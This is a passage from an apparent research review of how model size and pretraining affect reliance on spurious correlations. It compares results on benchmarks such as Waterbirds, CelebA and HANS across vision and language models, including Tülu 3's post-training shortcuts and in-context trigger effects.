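| SimCLR | 85% | 89% | 41% | 72% |
| Barlow Twins | 88% | 87% | 45% | 68% |

Pretraining with labels added 38 points on Waterbirds but only 2 on CelebA, similar to what Kirichenko and colleagues found. Pretraining probably helped more on Waterbirds partly because that dataset is small. But it still added 16 points on the much larger satellite dataset, which has over 75,000 training images, so the number of training images does not fully determine how much pretraining helps.

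ImageNet's labels seem to help with birds in particular. Pretraining with them gave scores 5 to 9 points higher on Waterbirds than pretraining on the images alone, but made almost no difference on CelebA. This would be expected if the Waterbirds score partly measures knowledge of bird categories. That concern applies to the standard ImageNet as well as ImageNet-22k, since both include many kinds of bird.

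The experiment used only one network size, so it cannot show whether a larger network would benefit more from pretraining. The results do suggest that size could help more on the satellite images than on CelebA. On CelebA, even a ResNet-50 trained from scratch encodes hair color well enough to reach 86%, which leaves little room for improvement from a larger network or better pretraining. On the satellite images, the best ResNet-50 result was 45%, while a ConvNeXt Small pretrained on ImageNet-22k reached 50.6%.

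### Weight decay and resampling

Some training choices, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights), change how much a model relies on spurious features but barely change how well it encodes the core feature. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with weight decay ranging from zero to ten times the strength that Kirichenko and colleagues used on Waterbirds.

On CelebA, the network trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy with its original last layer, about five points below the best, but the highest once that layer was retrained. On Waterbirds, a network trained without weight decay also did worse than some others at first but was close to the best after retraining. In both cases, weight decay had improved how the original classifiers used the features, but not the features themselves. On the satellite images, some weight decay did seem to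 improve the representation.

On MultiNLI, by contrast, a moderate weight decay penalty lowered BERT-Base's original score from 66.1% to 63.2% but slightly raised its score after retraining, from 73.8% to 74.6%. A penalty ten times as strong reduced these scores to 23.4% and 39.9%, so enough weight decay damages the representation as well.

Resampling the groups provides a closer comparison with the widening experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, which equalized the groups by reweighting. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on CelebA with several methods:

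| Training method | Original last layer | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 44.0% | 89.4% |
| Groups resampled, full training | 49.1% | 85.4% |
| Groups resampled, stopped early | 83.7% | 89.8% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 90.6% | 91.1% |

Without early stopping, resampling lowered the score by almost 35 points with the original last layer but only 4.4 with a new one, so most of the failure was in the last layer. The 4.4-point loss is larger than the variation between runs, which suggests that long training with resampled groups also damaged the representation a little. On Waterbirds, early stopping raised the score by about 10 points with the original last layer but made almost no difference with a new one.

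These results make it more plausible that Sagawa and colleagues' wide CelebA networks still encoded hair color well even though their worst-group accuracy had dropped sharply. However, the network in these results was pretrained and was tested at only one size.

The group DRO result is a useful check on the measure because it shows that a new last layer does not automatically raise worst-group accuracy when the original one already uses the features well. Retraining the last layer added only half a point on CelebA, and on Waterbirds it lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 89.9%.

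### Newer backbones

The clearest comparison of sizes in image models comes from DINOv2, a family of vision transformers pretrained without labels. In *A²*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) froze models with 21 million, 86 million and 1.1 billion parameters. They fitted one linear layer to balanced data for each size, and also an ordinary linear classifier for the smallest and the largest. They used Waterbirds, two versions of Spawrious (generated pictures of dog breeds on misleading backgrounds), and photographs of cats and dogs whose surroundings differ between training and testing.

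| Dataset | Ordinary classifier: small, giant | Balanced last layer: small, base, giant |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.7%, 92.8% | 90.4%, 94.0%, 96.4% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 71.7%, 77.7% | 74.9%, 84.5%, 89.9% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 25.0%, 52.4% | 49.9%, 69.7%, 73.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 56.0%, 76.8% | 54.5%, 65.9%, 74.2% |

With a balanced last layer, accuracy rose with each increase in backbone size on all four tasks. The backbones were frozen, so the larger ones must have encoded the animals in a more usable form before they were given the biased data. Larger backbones also give the last layer more inputs, which may explain part of the gain.

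The ordinary classifiers' reliance on spurious features did not change consistently with model size. On Waterbirds, the giant model gained 3.6 points from balancing, compared with 17.7 for the small one. On the one-to-one version of Spawrious, the giant model gained more, 12.2 points compared with 3.2. An ordinary classifier therefore may not make good use of the core feature even when the backbone encodes it better.

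The Waterbirds result is consistent with the earlier conjecture about memorization, which says that a classifier should prefer the bird to the background once the bird features are wrong for fewer than 5% of the training images. With a balanced last layer, average test error was 7.6% for the small model and 1.9% for the giant one. By this measure, the background is a better predictor than the bird features for the small model but not for the giant one. However, test error is only a rough substitute for training-set error, and two models are too few to establish a threshold.

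Rammohan and colleagues also found that larger self-supervised transformers concentrate less of their attention on the bird. In the last layer of the newer DINOv3, a model with 21 million parameters put 76.7% of its attention inside a box around the bird, compared with 57.7% for one with 6.7 billion. In the larger DINOv2 models, however, attention was most concentrated on the bird some layers before the last, so last-layer attention alone is a poor measure of what the representation contains and doesn't show that larger models encode birds less well.

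Increasing the size of models pretrained on images with text helps less once a correction has removed much of the background's influence. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) applied such a correction to CLIP and the similar SigLIP 2, using a version of Waterbirds with no minority examples in training. Worst-group accuracy for the base, large and huge transformers was 90.6%, 93.7% and 94.0% with CLIP, and 92.4%, 95.3% and 95.6% with SigLIP 2. Moving from base to large added about three points, but moving from large to huge made no clear difference.

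CLIP without fine-tuning is another way to see how much the classifier matters, because the phrases it compares with an image act as the last layer. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) tested two sizes of CLIP on a version of Waterbirds with a second spurious feature besides the background:

| Phrases used as the classifier | Base transformer | Large transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Worded around species | 73.6% | 83.5% |
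| Plain class names | 46.3% | 74.3% |
| Worded around habitats | 32.8% | 34.5% |

The image features are the same in every row, yet the apparent benefit of size ranges from 1.7 to 28 points. After ordinary fine-tuning, the large model led by 4 points (85.4% to 81.4%). With the paper's method for removing shortcuts, it led by only 0.5 points (99.3% to 98.8%), although scores this close to 100% can't differ by much.

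## Language models of different sizes trained on the same data

Language models are trained on far more data in pretraining than in *post-training*, the later stage that teaches them how to respond to users. If size and pretraining protect a model from spurious features, the largest language models should rely little on accidental correlations in their post-training data.

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared three sizes of Tülu 3 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters), a post-trained version of the language model Llama 3.1. All three were fine-tuned on the same published supervised data, about 940,000 prompts with example answers. All three learned accidental correlations from this data, with no clear trend by size.

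### Accidental correlations in Tülu 3

To find such correlations, Murray and colleagues first search for prompts that produce a particular kind of bad response, such as unrequested computer code. One language model writes prompts that combine up to five features, such as a topic or a style. Tülu 3 answers them, and another language model scores how bad each answer is. Features of the prompts that led to worse answers then appear more often in the next round.

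They next trace the bad responses to the training data. A language model describes each training prompt and each answer in ten short phrases. The method then finds the 1,000 answer descriptions closest to the fault in the bad response and counts the kinds of prompt that came with them. For unrequested code, 831 of the 1,000 came with prompts in formal, elaborate language. The word "elucidate", for instance, appears about 2,000 times in the training data, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset.

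Murray and colleagues measure the effect of a correlation by adding the suspected feature to ordinary prompts and comparing how often the behavior occurs with and without it. When they added LaTeX, a typesetting code, to math questions, Tülu 3 used a mathematical software library 50% more often. It had no access to that library, so its answers contained invented outputs and its accuracy fell.

They compared the three model sizes on three correlations:

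- questions in Malay or Indonesian, which led to short answers;
- the phrase "Write a Python function", which led to code without an introductory sentence;
- math problems with a character's backstory, which led to a particular solution format.

The 8-billion-parameter model picked up the correlations most consistently, but the effect was substantial at every size, including in a model with 50 times as many parameters.

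This comparison measures reliance on spurious features, as pasting the same bird onto two backgrounds does, but not how well the models encode what the user needs. After the shared stage, the three models went through similar but not identical training. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this later training strengthened some correlations and weakened others, so size may not explain every difference between the models.

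We also have less reason to expect size to help here than on Waterbirds, because the training data may contain almost nothing that contradicts the correlation. In one case, 93% of the answers to two-part math questions ended with the phrase "I hope it is correct". A model of any size that fitted these data perfectly would reproduce this pattern.

About 250 of Tülu 3's training prompts ask when someone invented a thing they did not invent, and the answers correct the mistake. After training on them, Tülu 3 also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. In retrained models, adding counterexamples (true claims with correct answers) or removing some of the false claims made such denials less common.

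### Encoding a feature and preferring it

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested separately which features a model encodes and which it prefers to use. They pretrained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on 1 million to 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa-Base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

Each model was first fine-tuned to detect one feature at a time. Four features were linguistic, such as whether the main verb ends in "ing", and five were superficial, such as whether "the" comes before "a". The test sentences came from different templates than the training sentences, so a model could not succeed by memorization. Most models passed nearly all these tests, even with 1 million words of pretraining. Models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two of the linguistic features.

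They then trained the models on ambiguous data for 20 tasks, each pairing a linguistic feature with a superficial one. In one task, every training sentence labeled 1 had a main verb ending in "ing" and had "the" before "a", while sentences labeled 0 had neither property. A model could fit this data perfectly with either feature. Each test sentence had only one of the two properties, and the verb determined the correct label, so a model that used only the order of "the" and "a" would get every test sentence wrong.

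Only RoBERTa-Base showed a consistent preference for linguistic features, and even it often used the superficial one. Warstadt and colleagues also replaced up to 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples, in which only the linguistic feature matched the label. Models with more pretraining needed fewer of them to switch:

| Words seen in pretraining | Counterexamples at which the linguistic feature began to win |
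|---|---|
| 1 million | switch still incomplete at 100 |
| 10 million | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | already partway through the switch at 0 |

The models therefore needed at most about 100 million words to encode the core features well, but somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion before they tended to use them without counterexamples.

The memorization argument also cannot fully explain this result. With 100 counterexamples, a model that used the superficial feature had to memorize all 100, while one that used a well-encoded linguistic feature had to memorize almost none. Yet the model with the least pretraining still often used the superficial feature. How easily a model can use each feature probably matters too.

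The experiment can't isolate the effect of model size, because Warstadt and colleagues chose a suitable size for each amount of pretraining data. The largest size they considered was RoBERTa-Base. Their encoding test is also easier to pass than one that fits a linear classifier to a frozen network, because fine-tuning could change the whole model.

Later results suggest that the amount of pretraining does not by itself determine which features a model prefers. *BabyLM*, a competition for models trained on small amounts of text, used the same tasks. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), most entries preferred superficial features, but a few architectures strongly preferred linguistic ones in some tasks.

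### A few hundred counterexamples

Real training sets usually contain some counterexamples to a spurious correlation, and pretrained models seem to depend on them. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on the full MultiNLI training set of 393,000 sentence pairs. The spurious feature was word overlap, since a second sentence that repeats the words of the first usually follows from it.

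The models were tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs with high word overlap. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists." In half of the HANS pairs the second sentence does follow from the first, so a model that relied entirely on overlap would score 50%. A similar test measured how well the models recognized paraphrases among questions from Quora. Its test set, PAWS, contains pairs of questions that use the same words in a different order.

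| Model | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, from scratch | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT-Base | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-Large | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 77.1% | 39.5% |

These are average accuracies, not worst-group accuracies. If both models were right on nearly all the HANS pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, BERT-Base was right on only about 25% of the other pairs and BERT-Large on about 43%.

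On HANS, the larger BERT model scored 9 points higher than the smaller one. The difference was only 3 points for RoBERTa, which was pretrained on ten times as much text. More pretraining reduced the benefit of size here, whereas it increased the benefit in several image experiments. On PAWS, size made no consistent difference.

MultiNLI contains 727 counterexamples like those in HANS, in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first but the second does not follow from it. To test whether the models had learned from such pairs, Tu and colleagues removed pairs in which the second sentence did not follow, starting with those with the highest word overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS, no better than models trained from scratch, though RoBERTa-Large was slightly more resistant. Removing the same number of random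 pairs had little effect.

Pretraining thus helped the models learn from rare counterexamples, but they still needed some to learn from. The Quora data contain only 247 counterexamples like those in PAWS, which are also harder to learn than those in HANS. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 12,000 examples of each kind, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but rose slowly to about 90% on PAWS. Low scores on PAWS may therefore reflect difficulty in learning the core feature as well as reliance on word overlap.

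Other early experiments also found that larger models did better on HANS. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) compared five sizes of BERT and found that the larger ones relied less on word overlap. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) found a similar benefit but showed that it can be fragile. RoBERTa-Large did well on HANS after training on a selected quarter of MultiNLI, but lost this ability when the researchers added biased examples amounting to another 13% of the data.

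Single runs are also unreliable. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found that models with similar MultiNLI results scored from 5% to 55% on one type of HANS example. Tu and colleagues averaged five runs, so chance is unlikely to explain BERT-Large's 9-point advantage.

### Newer models and smaller training sets

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned much larger models on only 128 examples, with three runs each. They used two families, OPT and OLMo 2. After training on MultiNLI, with two labels instead of three, the accuracies were:

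| Model | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 81.6% | 51.7% |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 84.7% | 55.5% |
| OPT, 13 billion | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| OPT, 30 billion | 89.0% | 59.3% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 75.1% | 52.7% |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 61.2% | 51.3% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 87.4% | 61.5% |

HANS accuracy rose steadily with size in OPT but not in OLMo 2. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 also did badly on MultiNLI, so it may have failed to learn the task from so few examples. These results are weak evidence about reliance on spurious features in particular, because the standard deviations on HANS were as high as 7.8 points and larger models usually did better on both tests.

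Even the 32-billion-parameter model scored well below RoBERTa-Large, which has roughly a hundredth as many parameters. A shortage of counterexamples may explain the gap, although the fine-tuning methods also differed. At the rate Tu and colleagues found, a random sample of 128 MultiNLI pairs would contain only about 0.2 HANS-type counterexamples on average.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted artificial patterns in 10% or 90% of the post-training data for Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They compared supervised fine-tuning with two methods, DPO and KTO, that also learn from rejected answers. Many of the patterns hardly changed accuracy. The largest effect came from training models to reply "no answer" to questions about a passage. The table shows accuracy with the pattern in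 10% and then 90% of the data:

| Training method | 3 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.2%, 12.2% | 48.2%, 13.3% | 47.2%, 7.0% |
| KTO | 28.2%, 21.9% | 29.7%, 6.9% | 34.1%, 31.2% |
| DPO | 26.7%, 26.9% | 31.3%, 25.0% | 34.8%, 33.3% |

The largest model lost the most with supervised fine-tuning but very little with the other two methods. Shuieh and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more robust overall, but they call the evidence inconclusive. The test is also an imperfect one for spurious features, because a model that always replies "no answer", like a classifier that favors the larger class, has learned which answer is common but hasn't necessarily used any misleading part of the input.

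*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tested models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters and found that stronger spurious correlations made them worse at recalling facts about people and less likely to decline questions about people they did not know. Both problems persisted in the larger models.

### Memorization without a spurious feature

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models memorize facts instead of learning the structure behind them. They continued pretraining models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on data that included statements about eight invented things. The things belonged to a tree of categories, and those closer together in the tree shared more properties. The training data gave one extra property for only one member of a pair. Sobotka and colleagues then measured how much more probable that property became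 for the other member than properties from other categories.

With the same added data, larger models generalized less within the categories. In the model family with the most sizes, larger models also memorized the facts faster. But models of the same size generalized more when they had more ordinary pretraining beforehand.

This resembles the contrast between widening a network on fixed data and starting from better pretrained features, but it is only indirect evidence about spurious correlations because the data contained no misleading feature and the test measured generalization from one thing to another. Sobotka and colleagues propose that faster memorization weakens the pressure to learn the categories, but the experiments do not establish that faster memorization causes the loss.

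Better test performance and more memorization can also occur together. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), which tested models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the larger models generally did better on test questions. After excessive training, however, they assigned much lower probabilities to the correct test text than the smaller models did.

### Shortcuts in prompts

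Language models can also pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so the theories about memorization and loss weights do not apply directly. A model's reliance on a shortcut in its prompt shows how it uses the examples it receives, not what it learned in fine-tuning.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, gave models four labeled examples and added a trigger, an irrelevant word or sentence, to the examples with one label. They then added the same trigger to test examples with the other label. The drop in accuracy measures how much a model relies on the trigger. They report that larger models rely more on these shortcuts.

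The evidence for a trend is uneven. GPT-2 Base was close to chance even without a trigger, so its small losses with the trigger word do not show that it ignored the shortcut. For the OPT models, averaging over four datasets and both triggers gives:

| OPT model | Accuracy without trigger | Drop with trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 19.2 points | 64.9% |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 18.2 points | 64.6% |
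| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 19.5 points | 67.3% |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 25.9 points | 64.1% |

Only the largest model had a clearly larger drop in accuracy. It also started with the highest accuracy, and all four models did about equally well with the trigger present. The results support the claim that the largest model relies more on the spurious feature, but not that accuracy falls as models grow.

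Other prompting experiments from that period also give conflicting results on size. *Hindsight neglect* is a test in which the examples in the prompt have correct labels but suggest the wrong rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier results in which models started near chance on this test and fell below it as training computation increased. On HANS, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reported that a model with 530 billion parameters largely avoided the word-overlap shortcut when its prompt included two examples. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) found that the pretraining text and the kind of supervision explained more of the variation between models than size did, and that models pretrained on code generalized better.

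Those models are all old now, but newer ones also show greater sensitivity to prompts. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) found that irrelevant text could steer a model's answers, and that the effect seemed to grow with model capacity within the Qwen family.
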